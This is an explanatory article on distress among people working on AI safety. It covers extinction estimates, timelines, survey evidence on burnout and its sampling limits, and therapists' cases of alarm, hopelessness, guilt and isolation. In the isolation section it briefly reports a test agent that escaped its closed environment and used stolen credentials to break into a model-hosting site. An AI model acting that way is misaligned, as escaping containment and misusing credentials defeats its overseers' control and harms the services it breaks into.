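# Anxiety, burnout and despair in the AI safety community

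## Who works on AI catastrophe and what they believe about it

The AI safety community consists of researchers, policy staff, advocates and students who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them believe that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, and some expect this within a few years. Since at least the early 2020s, members have written publicly about the fear and exhaustion of living with that belief, their guilt over resting, and their suspicion that their work will change nothing.

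Believing that AI could cause human extinction can wear a person down, and so can a demanding job. Either can be enough on its own, since an accountant can burn out from seventy-hour weeks and someone who doesn't work in AI can lose sleep over extinction. People in AI safety often have both the belief and the demanding job, and even they can find it hard to tell which is causing their distress.

### The community and its forums

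The leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams that study and test the companies' own models. Some governments run institutes for this work, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, do technical research. Others work on policy or, like PauseAI, campaign to stop AI development. Other researchers are funded by grants and work alone or in small groups. Newcomers mostly enter the field through university groups and research fellowships such as MATS, which gives them an experienced mentor. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, has supplied much of the field's funding and many of its staff.

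The field is small and young. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at organisations devoted to AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Slightly more than half did technical research. The 2025 count is probably too low, since it leaves out academics who do the same work in departments not labelled AI safety. AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, so people trying to enter the field may well outnumber those with settled jobs in it.

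Worry about losing control of AI also extends well beyond safety teams. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People from other disciplines are also moving into AI safety. Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced a move into the field.

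Much of the writing about how people in AI safety feel appeared on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong grew up around essays on rationality and AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI would probably be lethal. The EA Forum serves effective altruists. Members already used both sites to argue about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so someone who had just accepted a frightening argument could describe its effect to readers who knew the argument and agreed it was worth being upset about. Pseudonyms are normal on both sites, which probably makes such posts easier to write.

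Before 2022 such posts were scattered. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 set off a burst of them, and within the month Scammell and DivineMango (2022) had enough material for a compilation, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. The second edition, of April 2023, added resources to every section. Its main list has fourteen entries on how to face the prospect of catastrophe, some concerned mostly with wellbeing and others mostly with determination. Other lists cover guilt, sorrow, avoidance and the fear of not being good enough. The compilation is good evidence that the subject mattered to many people on these sites, but poor evidence of how many were in distress, since members who felt fine had little reason to post. The subject received wide press attention only in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic.

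### p(doom)

Members often express their worry as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term was insider slang until September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed that figure alongside older ones of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". The mathematician Gowers wrote that October that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years was not an extreme position. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), another mathematician, Klainerman, calls it irresponsible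 to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger's is for extinction, while Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes in which people survive. The period matters as much as the event. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in the field estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median was 25%, which is higher than Hubinger's 10% but comes to only about 4% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. Most people in the field instead expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable AI, so one can infer little about the next few years from someone's p(doom) without knowing when they expect that arrival.

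People in the community disagree very widely even when they all answer the same question. The 59 estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The organisers had invited these respondents to a meeting about existential risk, so the group as a whole leaned towards concern. Some respondents also distinguished between the two outcomes, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

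AI researchers in general are less worried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, 1,321 answered a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with the estimates of an audience at a Harvard event, whose mean beforehand was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the question was worded slightly differently, and more than two years had passed since the survey, so the gap is better evidence of who attends such events than of which group is right.

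AI researchers appear calmer still when asked an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. The team's own summary, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". This finding is compatible with the earlier estimates, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name something more immediate as the main worry.

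Informed people may disagree so much about AI catastrophe partly because some have read less about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic concepts from safety research. Not knowing the arguments could explain their lack of concern, but people who find catastrophe implausible also have less reason to study the arguments.

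Other critics object to giving a number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage from a company's alignment lead sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes the same complaint about missing data. This criticism seems right, since a p(doom) is a statement of belief and nobody can check it against a track record, as they can a weather forecaster's predictions. Axios noted that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds. But the study of distress is concerned with the belief itself, because someone who sincerely holds a 30% estimate has to live with it whether or not it is well founded.

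### Timelines

A person's timelines are their estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human experts. Timelines often affect daily life more directly than p(doom) does, because they determine whether the person expects the danger during their own working years or in a grandchild's old age.

In late 2026 the best-known short timelines came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the group's forecasters thought this likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

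Less than three months earlier, the forecaster with the shortest timelines, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced the group's revision most. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo had already revised his forecasts earlier in the year. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. People who plan a career or a family around such forecasts have had to change their plans more than once in a year.

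Many informed people expect a longer wait. The 59 leading figures surveyed in February 2026 gave 2033 as the median year for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, with individual answers from 2027 to 2045. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about dates, and academics doubted explosive growth more than staff at the frontier companies did. Klainerman goes further and expects humans to keep supplying the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future.

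These answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116.

### Words for distress

Forum posts, surveys and news stories use a handful of psychological words loosely, often interchangeably. A hypothetical team with a grant application due on Friday shows how they differ.

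- **Burnout** is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness from prolonged work stress. The team's engineer has worked weekends for eight months, now needs a day for a paragraph that used to take an hour, and no longer cares whether it is right.
- **Anxiety** is persistent worry about what may happen, often with bodily tension or poor sleep. The policy analyst has energy to spare but uses it to check the budget for the ninth time while imagining the rejection letter.
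- **Depression**, in the clinical sense, is low mood or loss of interest that lasts for weeks and affects much of a person's life, along with such things as sleep, appetite and concentration. The research assistant has stopped writing, and has also stopped enjoying food, friends and a choir that has nothing to do with AI.
- **Hopelessness** is the belief that nothing one can do will change the outcome; "despair" is the same state when it is severe. The theorist sleeps well and enjoys dinner, but leaves the application blank because no grant, in the theorist's view, could alter what is coming.
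- **Chronic strain** is lasting difficulty resting, staying motivated or keeping boundaries in someone who still functions and meets no clinical diagnosis. The manager finishes everybody's sections, submits on time, and then answers email until two in the morning, as on most nights that year.

One person can be in several of these states at once, and hopelessness in particular often accompanies depression. People also use the words to mean different things. In an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, said that "burnout" can mean a loss of motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another. Most surveys let respondents decide for themselves whether the word applies, so a count of people who report burnout combines these different conditions.

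Fear in proportion to a danger that someone believes in is different from all of these. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that Kokotajlo wrote of feeling fear, sadness and anger when he shared the November forecasts on X. Those feelings are unsurprising in someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is probably a year away. Gowers describes being apprehensive about even forming such a belief. He had put off reading about extinction risk because, if he came to think there was a 30% chance of it within five years, he might be unable to look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Klainerman would say that such fears rest on bad forecasts, but they are not a disorder whether or not the forecasts are right.

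Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, asked how much fear a real catastrophe would warrant. She contrasted everyday worries, most of which get more attention than they deserve, with a threat to everyone alive, which may deserve more than any person can give it. Greenberg answered by asking what the fear does for the person who has it. Hypervigilance, a constant state of readiness for danger that can show up as compulsive checking of AI news, prepares someone for drastic action, but over months and years it harms body and mind, however large the threat. On this view, fear becomes a problem when it stops helping the person act or rest, however high or low their p(doom).

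### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about distress in the AI safety community from four kinds of evidence. First-person accounts describe in detail how distress feels and what the writer thinks caused it, but they come only from people who chose to publish, and people in distress may misjudge its causes. Therapists can notice patterns across many clients, but they meet only people who seek help, and confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking what they report. Journalists can reach people who would never post on a forum and can check one account against another, but they look for striking cases and often have to keep their sources anonymous. Only surveys can measure how common distress is, but their results don't apply to the whole community unless the people who answered resemble those who did not.

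## How common the distress is: the surveys and their limits

Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking ran the most detailed survey of distress among people who work on catastrophic risks, and he presented the results on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2026. More than half of the respondents reported burnout, and nearly half had considered cutting back or leaving because the work was so hard on them psychologically. But there were only about 80 respondents, they worked on several causes besides AI, and they had all chosen to answer a survey about psychological challenges. The true rates in AI safety could be much lower, though probably not so low that distress is rare.

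### The Greenberg survey

Clearer Thinking advertised an anonymous survey on the EA Forum to people who worked, or had worked, on "high-impact problems" such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety. The survey took about five minutes without the optional sections and 10 to 15 minutes with them.

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the number of answers per question ranged from about 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. Rodriguez's (2026) written summary of the interview gives a total of about 80. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Their causes included AI and other existential risks, factory farming, and building the EA community.

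The team asked whether people experienced psychological challenges in this work, how big the challenges were, what kind they were, and what had helped. Respondents chose the kinds of challenge they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six. When asked what had helped, some wrote that starting on concrete work had reduced their anxiety.

The most common problem was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's position (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer people reported loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), interpersonal difficulties (28%) or fear of death (22%). On average, each person reported about four of these nine problems, so the list probably included other items.

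In the same survey, 52% of respondents said these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez found this surprising, given how many had thought about leaving, and wondered whether the questionnaires for those two disorders were missing something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a great deal without either disorder. Most respondents seem to have had chronic strain instead. Therapists Rodriguez consulted described similar strain in their clients.

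The gap between the 29% with hopelessness or depression and the very few cases of major depression is probably partly due to the different periods covered. Screening questionnaires for depression usually ask how often a person has had each symptom in the past two weeks, while someone can tick "hopelessness or depression" on a list because of one bad winter. Greenberg's team may also have missed the people with the most serious illness, who might have stopped working or had no energy for a survey.

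The other percentages are imprecise in similar ways. Greenberg described the 59% as people with "some experience with burnout", which could include someone who recovered three years ago. The 45% groups people who once considered a four-day week with people who have drafted a resignation letter. Greenberg also pointed out that the most common problems are not necessarily the most severe. Trouble switching off is the most common, at 68%, but the 22% who fear death may suffer more from that fear than most of the 68% do from trouble switching off.

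The headline results also pool respondents who work on different causes, which probably produce different kinds of distress. Applying those results to AI safety alone assumes that the differences are small. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to fear death that a campaigner against battery cages lacks. If half the respondents worked on AI and nobody else reported a fear of death, the rate among the AI respondents would be 44%, twice the published figure. Guilt, by contrast, could be more common among animal advocates, because animals are suffering on farms today and an advocate can feel responsible for every day of it.

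### Sampling error and self-selection

If the respondents were a random sample of everyone who does this kind of work, the standard error of a 59% result from 80 people would be √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 80), or about 5.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 11 points either way, so the true rate of burnout could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 70%. The margin is about 12 points for a question with 60 answers and about 9 for one with 110. Margins this wide make the ranking of problems nearly meaningless, since imposter syndrome and burnout differ by only one person out of 80.

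A larger sample would shrink that error but wouldn't fix self-selection, which occurs when people with a problem are more likely than others to answer a survey about it. Clearer Thinking's notice described the survey as being about psychological challenges and what helps with them, so people who had spent a year burnt out may have been more likely to respond than contented colleagues. Self-selection may have continued within the survey. If 110 people answered one question and only 60 answered another, nearly half of the first group skipped the second question or had already left the survey, and those who stayed may have had the most to report.

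A made-up example shows how much a survey can overstate burnout when burnt-out workers are more likely to answer it. Of 1,000 workers, 420 are burnt out. One in ten of the burnt-out workers answers, but only one in twenty of the others does. The survey gets 42 answers from burnt-out workers and 29 from the others, so the measured burnout rate is 59% when the true rate is 42%.

More generally, let *q* be the share of respondents who report a problem, and let *r* be how many times as likely people with the problem were to answer. The true rate is then

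*q* ÷ (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 0.59, the formula gives 42% when *r* is 2 and 32% when *r* is 3. The table below shows the same calculations for other results, assuming 80 answers to each question.

| Result | Reported | Range from sampling error alone | True rate if those affected were twice as likely to answer | True rate if three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 58–78% | 52% | 41% |
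| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% | 42% | 32% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% | 37% | 28% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% | 17% | 12% |
| Fear of death | 22% | 13–31% | 12% | 9% |
| At least moderately less effective | 52% | 41–63% | 35% | 27% |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% | 29% | 21% |

Uneven response rates and sampling error can skew the estimate in the same direction. If burnt-out people were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, the true rate of burnout could be anywhere from 24% to 44% after allowing for sampling error.

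The real value of *r* is unknown and could be below 1. Burnt-out people may ignore another questionnaire, and although former workers were welcome to take part, those who quit in exhaustion may no longer read the EA Forum. If people with burnout were only half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true rate would be 74%. Given how Clearer Thinking advertised the survey, it seems more likely that people with burnout were more inclined to answer, but the results don't rule out the reverse.

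Without an assumption about the people who did not answer, we can learn almost nothing from the survey about how common burnout is. Even if all 80 respondents had worked in AI safety, they would be only about 7% of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025. About 47 of the 80 reported burnout, so the rate among all 1,100 could be anything from 4%, if nobody else was burnt out, to 97%, if everybody else was. Neither extreme is believable, so in practice everyone who uses the survey makes some such assumption.

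On the assumptions in the table, burnout still affects about a third of the people in these causes, and about a fifth have considered cutting back or leaving. These estimates are high enough to call the distress common, but they don't show that most people in the field are burnt out, as a quick reader might conclude from the 59%.

### Surveys of the wider community

Putting a mental health question in a survey that people answer for other reasons reduces self-selection. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has done this in its survey of effective altruists. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 36.8% of respondents said that EA ideas and the EA community had improved their mental health, 13.6% said these had somewhat worsened it, and 2.8% said they had greatly worsened it. 36.0% saw no real change. The 2024 results were similar, with 36.9% reporting an improvement and 14.3% a decline.

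These results are much more positive than Greenberg's, but respondents were answering a different question. A job in AI safety can burn a researcher out even if that researcher thinks friends from EA have done more good than harm. The EA Survey also includes students and people whose main concern is global poverty, and it does not report mental health results separately for those who work on AI.

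The closest thing to a separate result for AI safety workers is the one for highly engaged effective altruists, who probably include many of them. In 2024, 18.3% of highly engaged respondents said their mental health had got worse, about twice the 8.9% among the less engaged. But more of them also said it had improved (39.9% against 32.9%), and the two groups' average scores were almost identical. Deeper involvement seems to go with stronger effects in both directions, so a community could look healthy on average while almost a fifth of its most committed members felt that it had harmed them.

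One reader of the 2022 results asked what a normal answer to the mental health question would be. The survey team replied that no comparison group was clearly suitable, because movements differ so much in who joins them. The team suggested comparing the results with people's expectations instead, since some believed EA often damages the mental health of those involved. *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, a post on the EA Forum, makes that comparison and concludes that the evidence "lightly" favours EA being good or neutral for most people who engage with it. It also warns that people who left after bad experiences are probably under-represented.

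In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. In the 2024 EA Survey, 85.9% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in EA in three years, and only 4.7% thought it unlikely. Staying in a movement is different from staying in a job, and people who had already left mostly didn't answer. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many more people think about leaving than expect to leave.

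Surveys devoted to mental health are harder to generalize from, because people with mental health problems may be more likely to answer them. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* covers 303 effective altruists and warns readers not to take its point estimates at face value. It found that 71% of respondents had been diagnosed with a mental disorder or suspected they had one. The analysis concluded that selection was certainly at work, but the data could not show whether EA attracts people with mental disorders or the survey attracted them from among effective altruists.

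Greenberg's survey has the same ambiguity, which the team might have reduced by adding the EA Survey's mental health question and comparing the answers. Suppose 40% of Greenberg's respondents had said that EA had worsened their mental health, compared with the 18.3% of highly engaged respondents who said so in the EA Survey. If the two surveys drew on similar populations, people with bad experiences would have been about three times as likely as others to answer Greenberg's, and the team could have used that value of *r* to correct the other results.

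Two more questionnaires might have added evidence, but no results from either seem to have appeared. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for effective altruists, conducted a survey on mental health and productivity that closed on 15 March 2026. It planned to publish community-wide results that April or May. The survey took about 15 minutes, and one commenter suggested that a five-minute version might draw significantly more responses. Length matters more than usual here because exhausted people are the most likely to abandon a long form.

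The other questionnaire, from 2025, was about the psychological effects of long-term engagement with AI. It was open to developers, researchers, policy staff, advocates and anyone else worried about where AI is heading, so even a full set of results would have described a much broader group than the AI safety community. In the invitation, the organiser also presented stress and anxiety about AI as an established problem, which may have put off people who felt fine.

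LessWrong's 2023 census drew 558 responses, but its published results have nothing on mental health. They show what members believed about the future of AI, including when it would match human experts at intellectual work, but not whether those who expected catastrophe were more distressed than the others.

A fellowship or research organisation could get a much better estimate by surveying everyone on its staff list. If 90% of them answered and 40% of those reported burnout, the true rate would be between 36% and 46%, depending on how the other 10% would have answered. Someone from outside would need to run the survey, since few people want to tell an employer or a funder that they can no longer concentrate. They would also need to ask a comparison group the same questions to find out whether the rate was unusual. Early-career academics, for instance, report many of the same problems at broadly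 similar rates.

### How much work the field loses

In 2026 a community member writing on the EA Forum about Greenberg's results asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to estimate how much productivity AI safety loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% interval of about 3% to 13%. The member had only skimmed the model's report but thought the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

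For a workforce of 1,100, a loss of 6.5% is equivalent to about 72 full-time people doing no work for a year, with an interval of 33 to 143 people.

Any such estimate is basically the share of people affected multiplied by the average share of their work that they lose. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said they were at least moderately less effective, and that figure could serve as the share affected. For the total loss to be 6.5%, those people would have to lose an average of 12.5% of their output, or five hours of a 40-hour week.

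Five hours a week is plausible, but so are many other numbers. If self-selection inflated the 52% and the true share is 27%, the field loses only a little over 3% of its work at the same five hours per distressed person. If the true share is 63%, the top of the sampling range, and each distressed person loses a full day a week, the loss is about 13%. These two cases span nearly all of the model's interval, and both are compatible with the survey. The 6.5% estimate rests mostly on a guess about how much work a distressed person loses, which Greenberg's respondents described only in words such as "moderately".

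Nobody can check the total either, because nobody measures the output of AI safety. A research paper, a briefing for a minister and a protest have no common unit. In research, a few projects also tend to matter far more than the rest. If that is true of AI safety, the loss depends heavily on whether the people running those projects are distressed, which an anonymous survey cannot show. The estimate also omits people who have left, unless it includes a separate allowance for them.

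The right comparison for distressed workers is also unclear. People in every occupation lose some work to poor mental health, so part of any loss would remain even if AI safety were no more distressing than other fields. Another forum member raised the harder problem that stress and effort in AI safety both come from the belief that the stakes are enormous and too few people are working on them. Without that belief, people in the field would probably sleep better, but many would work less or would never have joined. The loss that matters is the difference between what these people achieve now and what they would achieve with the same beliefs and less distress. Measuring even part of it would require helping a randomly chosen group of them and comparing their work with that of the others months later.

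The forum member who had asked for the estimate then did some self-described "fake math" and guessed that the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. One percent of the work of 1,100 people is the work of 11. At an illustrative $200,000 each per year in salary and overheads, those 11 cost $2.2 million a year. The lower guess therefore holds if their work is worth roughly what it costs, while tens of millions would require it to be worth several times as much, or the improvement to last for years. Neither calculation depends on whether the total loss is 3% or 13%, so a funder considering a mental health programme mainly needs to know how much work it would recover.

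## How believing in catastrophe produces distress

The belief that AI may soon kill everyone can keep a person in constant alarm or make their work seem futile. It can also make rest feel like negligence, isolate the person from family and friends, and cause grief for a future that may never come. Many people experience several of these at once, while others hold the belief for years without much distress.

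Therapists have described the patterns most fully. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez relayed observations from a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Another psychotherapist, who treats people in AI safety, published six short cases on LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2023. That therapist altered every case to keep clients from being recognised and didn't count how many clients fit each one, so the cases illustrate problems but can't show how common they are.

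### Constant alarm

The alarm often follows excitement. Rodriguez remembers a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She had learned something important that few people took seriously, she could work on it, and the ideas were as absorbing as good science fiction. The therapists told her many of their clients had felt the same. Greenberg thinks people are easily drawn to knowledge that seems special and important to the fate of the world, especially when it comes with a purpose and a community.

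Later, according to the therapists, some people slip into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. A new model, a forecast of shorter timelines or bad news about regulation can set it off. They compulsively check news sites and X and feel that they can't slow down. One of the psychotherapist's cases is Chang, who studies the inner workings of AI models at an AI company. Chang constantly checks AI safety accounts on X, spends much of their free time on LessWrong and podcasts, and has a paperclip tattoo that refers to a thought experiment in which an AI turns the world into paperclips.

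The same thing can happen to people outside the field. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, a content writer says she started out in 2023 wondering whether ChatGPT would take her job. She spent a month looking for an expert consensus that nothing drastic would happen, and couldn't find one. By the time she wrote the post, she was spending "every free second" looking up timelines and p(doom) estimates, which felt to her like getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors.

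So much exposure often doesn't dull the fear, although spending time around friendly dogs does help someone who is afraid of dogs. Greenberg explained why with the example of a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather reports constantly and cancels if the forecast is doubtful. From each safe flight he learns that flying is safe for people who check the weather, so he remains afraid and keeps checking. Someone who reads AI news every hour may likewise come to feel that reading it keeps disaster away. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the reader finds no new danger in the article and is only reminded of an old one.

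Rodriguez anticipated the objection that flying is safe and AI may not be. A nervous flyer can learn from experience that planes rarely crash, but no one can learn from any number of quiet days that AI won't kill everyone. People can still learn that ignoring the news for a weekend doesn't change the danger. This is harder for a policy analyst whose job is to follow developments, because some of the checking is necessary and feels the same as the rest.

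Alarm can also come back after years of calm. In 2026 a LessWrong user described having nightmares, ruminating a lot and starting to feel viscerally that AI might kill them within five years. They had felt this way briefly when they first encountered the arguments, and had since stayed calm mostly by thinking of reasons why language models would not lead to superintelligence. Then, over a few weeks, those reasons stopped convincing them. They expected the anxiety to get much worse as AI improved, which seems likely for anyone whose calm depends on a technical forecast.

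### Hopelessness

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that burnout and depression in the field usually come from a lack of hope rather than overwork. People are working on something they don't expect to succeed, and they expect to die if it fails.

Such work can still have a very high expected value. Suppose a researcher thinks a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the project saves eight million lives in expectation, far more than almost any other job could. But it makes no difference in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the researcher goes to work every morning expecting it to fail. According to the post, this is demotivating because evolution didn't equip people to feel motivated by expected values.

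Someone in this state may mistake it for ordinary exhaustion and take time off. The post describes many people who took weeks or months off and came back with the same problem, presumably because the odds of success hadn't improved. Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough to eat and drink but nothing worth doing. People who feel that way stop seeing friends and doing things they used to enjoy, which can lower their mood and make them withdraw further. If their remaining friends also feel hopeless, they will find it very hard to feel anything else.

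For some people, the sense of futility spreads to activities unrelated to AI safety. In another of the psychotherapist's cases, an engineer called Alex works at a startup that tries to slow ageing. Alex believes advanced AI will either destroy humanity or create a utopia in which nobody ages, concludes that the job is pointless either way, and quits. Alex also wonders whether it still makes sense to invest, exercise or floss.

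Alex's argument overlooks the possibility that AI will take much longer than expected. Even a one-in-five chance of another 20 years of ordinary life would justify a few minutes of flossing a day. Quitting the job is harder to fault because it also depends on how much the startup could achieve in those 20 years and what else Alex could do.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* gives no figures for its claim that hopelessness is the usual cause of burnout, and Greenberg's survey counts somewhat against it. In his survey, 59% of respondents reported burnout and only 29% reported hopelessness or depression. Even if all the hopeless respondents were burnt out, about half of the burnt-out respondents weren't hopeless. Hopelessness may be more common in AI safety than in the other cause areas he surveyed, but it would have to be much more common to account for most of the burnout.

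Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests two ways to tell whether the depression has a cause other than beliefs about AI. People who feel hopeless about most plans, including ones unrelated to AI, are probably depressed for some other reason. So are people who felt fine for years while giving AI safety poor odds, and only later became depressed. The second test could mislead someone who coped well with poor odds until a relationship ended, because the odds and the breakup may both be contributing. Depressed people may also misremember how hopeful they used to be.

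### Guilt about rest

Guilt mostly troubles people who still think their work matters. Rodriguez wrote in the episode's introduction that taking a weekend off "can feel morally indefensible" to someone trying to prevent human extinction.

Suppose a woman believes that her whole career, about 80,000 hours of work, will reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, her career would save roughly 8,000 lives in expectation, or one life for every ten hours of work. Taking a weekend trip instead of working 15 hours then seems to mean saving one and a half fewer lives.

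A person's seventieth hour of work in a week may achieve nothing, and a weekend away may improve her work for the next month, so it is a mistake to assume that all hours are equally productive. But she can only guess how much worse she would have worked without the break, whereas she knows how many hours she took off.

People who feel this way often work until they burn out. The therapists described a cycle in which clients put all their energy into work, neglect their own needs, burn out, and start again once they recover. One respondent to Greenberg's survey reported swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Burnout can also add to the distress. Dmitry, an undergraduate in the psychotherapist's case, works harder than ever, burns out without realising what has happened, and then becomes depressed that he can't work on AI safety.

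The guilt persists partly because the work has no natural end. Another survey respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Guilt also persists because it helps people get things done, at least for a while. Greenberg said that people who have always driven themselves with harsh self-criticism are afraid to give it up in case they stop achieving anything.

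Some of the guilt has little to do with saving lives. Rodriguez admitted on 80,000 Hours that she also wants people to admire her for working hard, and that she is attached to the idea of being one of the few who could make a difference. Greenberg pointed out that people who don't think they can make a difference have less reason to feel guilty, since they aren't responsible for what they can't change. This suggests that guilt and hopelessness tend to replace each other. For example, a researcher who loses faith in a project may feel less guilty about taking a day off but also see less reason to work.

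### Isolation

Isolation often begins when someone tries to explain the fear to people who don't share it. Chang, who lives far from the main centres of AI safety, talks about alignment at an aunt's birthday party. The family is mildly curious but moves on, and Chang feels they don't get it. The content writer had a harder time because her friends and family thought the subject was ridiculous. She had worked herself up over other worst-case scenarios before, so they had some reason to discount this one.

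In *Knowing too much alone*, a post from the summer of 2026, a coach who works with people in AI safety reports that the main problem is often that friends don't know enough to understand what is upsetting, rather than that they disagree. The conversation turns into a 20-minute explanation of alignment and timelines, or the friend immediately offers reassurance that somebody must have it under control.

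The coach gives the example of an OpenAI test agent that, in July 2026, escaped its closed environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. To people who already worried about containing AI, a hypothetical danger seemed to have become real. Outside the field, the press covered it briefly and life went on. The coach compares this to what happens to people with climate anxiety, who hear alarming news and find that nobody around them thinks it worth discussing.

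Therapists can add to the isolation. The psychotherapist describes the case of Bella, an anxious person who has recently become interested in AI safety and whose own therapist treats the fear as irrational. Bella becomes more anxious and feels that even a therapist can't understand. One LessWrong user reported getting only blank looks in two sessions of therapy. Even a sympathetic therapist may need most of a session to learn why someone finds a particular danger plausible, which leaves little time to talk about how the person is coping.

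After a few such conversations, many people stop bringing the subject up, and this may be true even among colleagues who share the fear. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Hutchinson (2026) writes that effective altruists usually discuss extinction in terms of probabilities and interventions, and that she avoids talking about her feelings mainly out of horror and a wish not to upset others. If her colleagues do the same, each can easily conclude that nobody else is struggling.

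Other people spend nearly all their time with those who agree with them. They get more understanding but less rest from the subject. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been to social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a conversation about anything except AI. People who share the fear can also quarrel. The therapists had clients who could no longer relate to close friends because they disagreed about AI. Someone who thinks safety jobs at OpenAI bring catastrophe closer may feel that a friend who takes one is helping to end the world.

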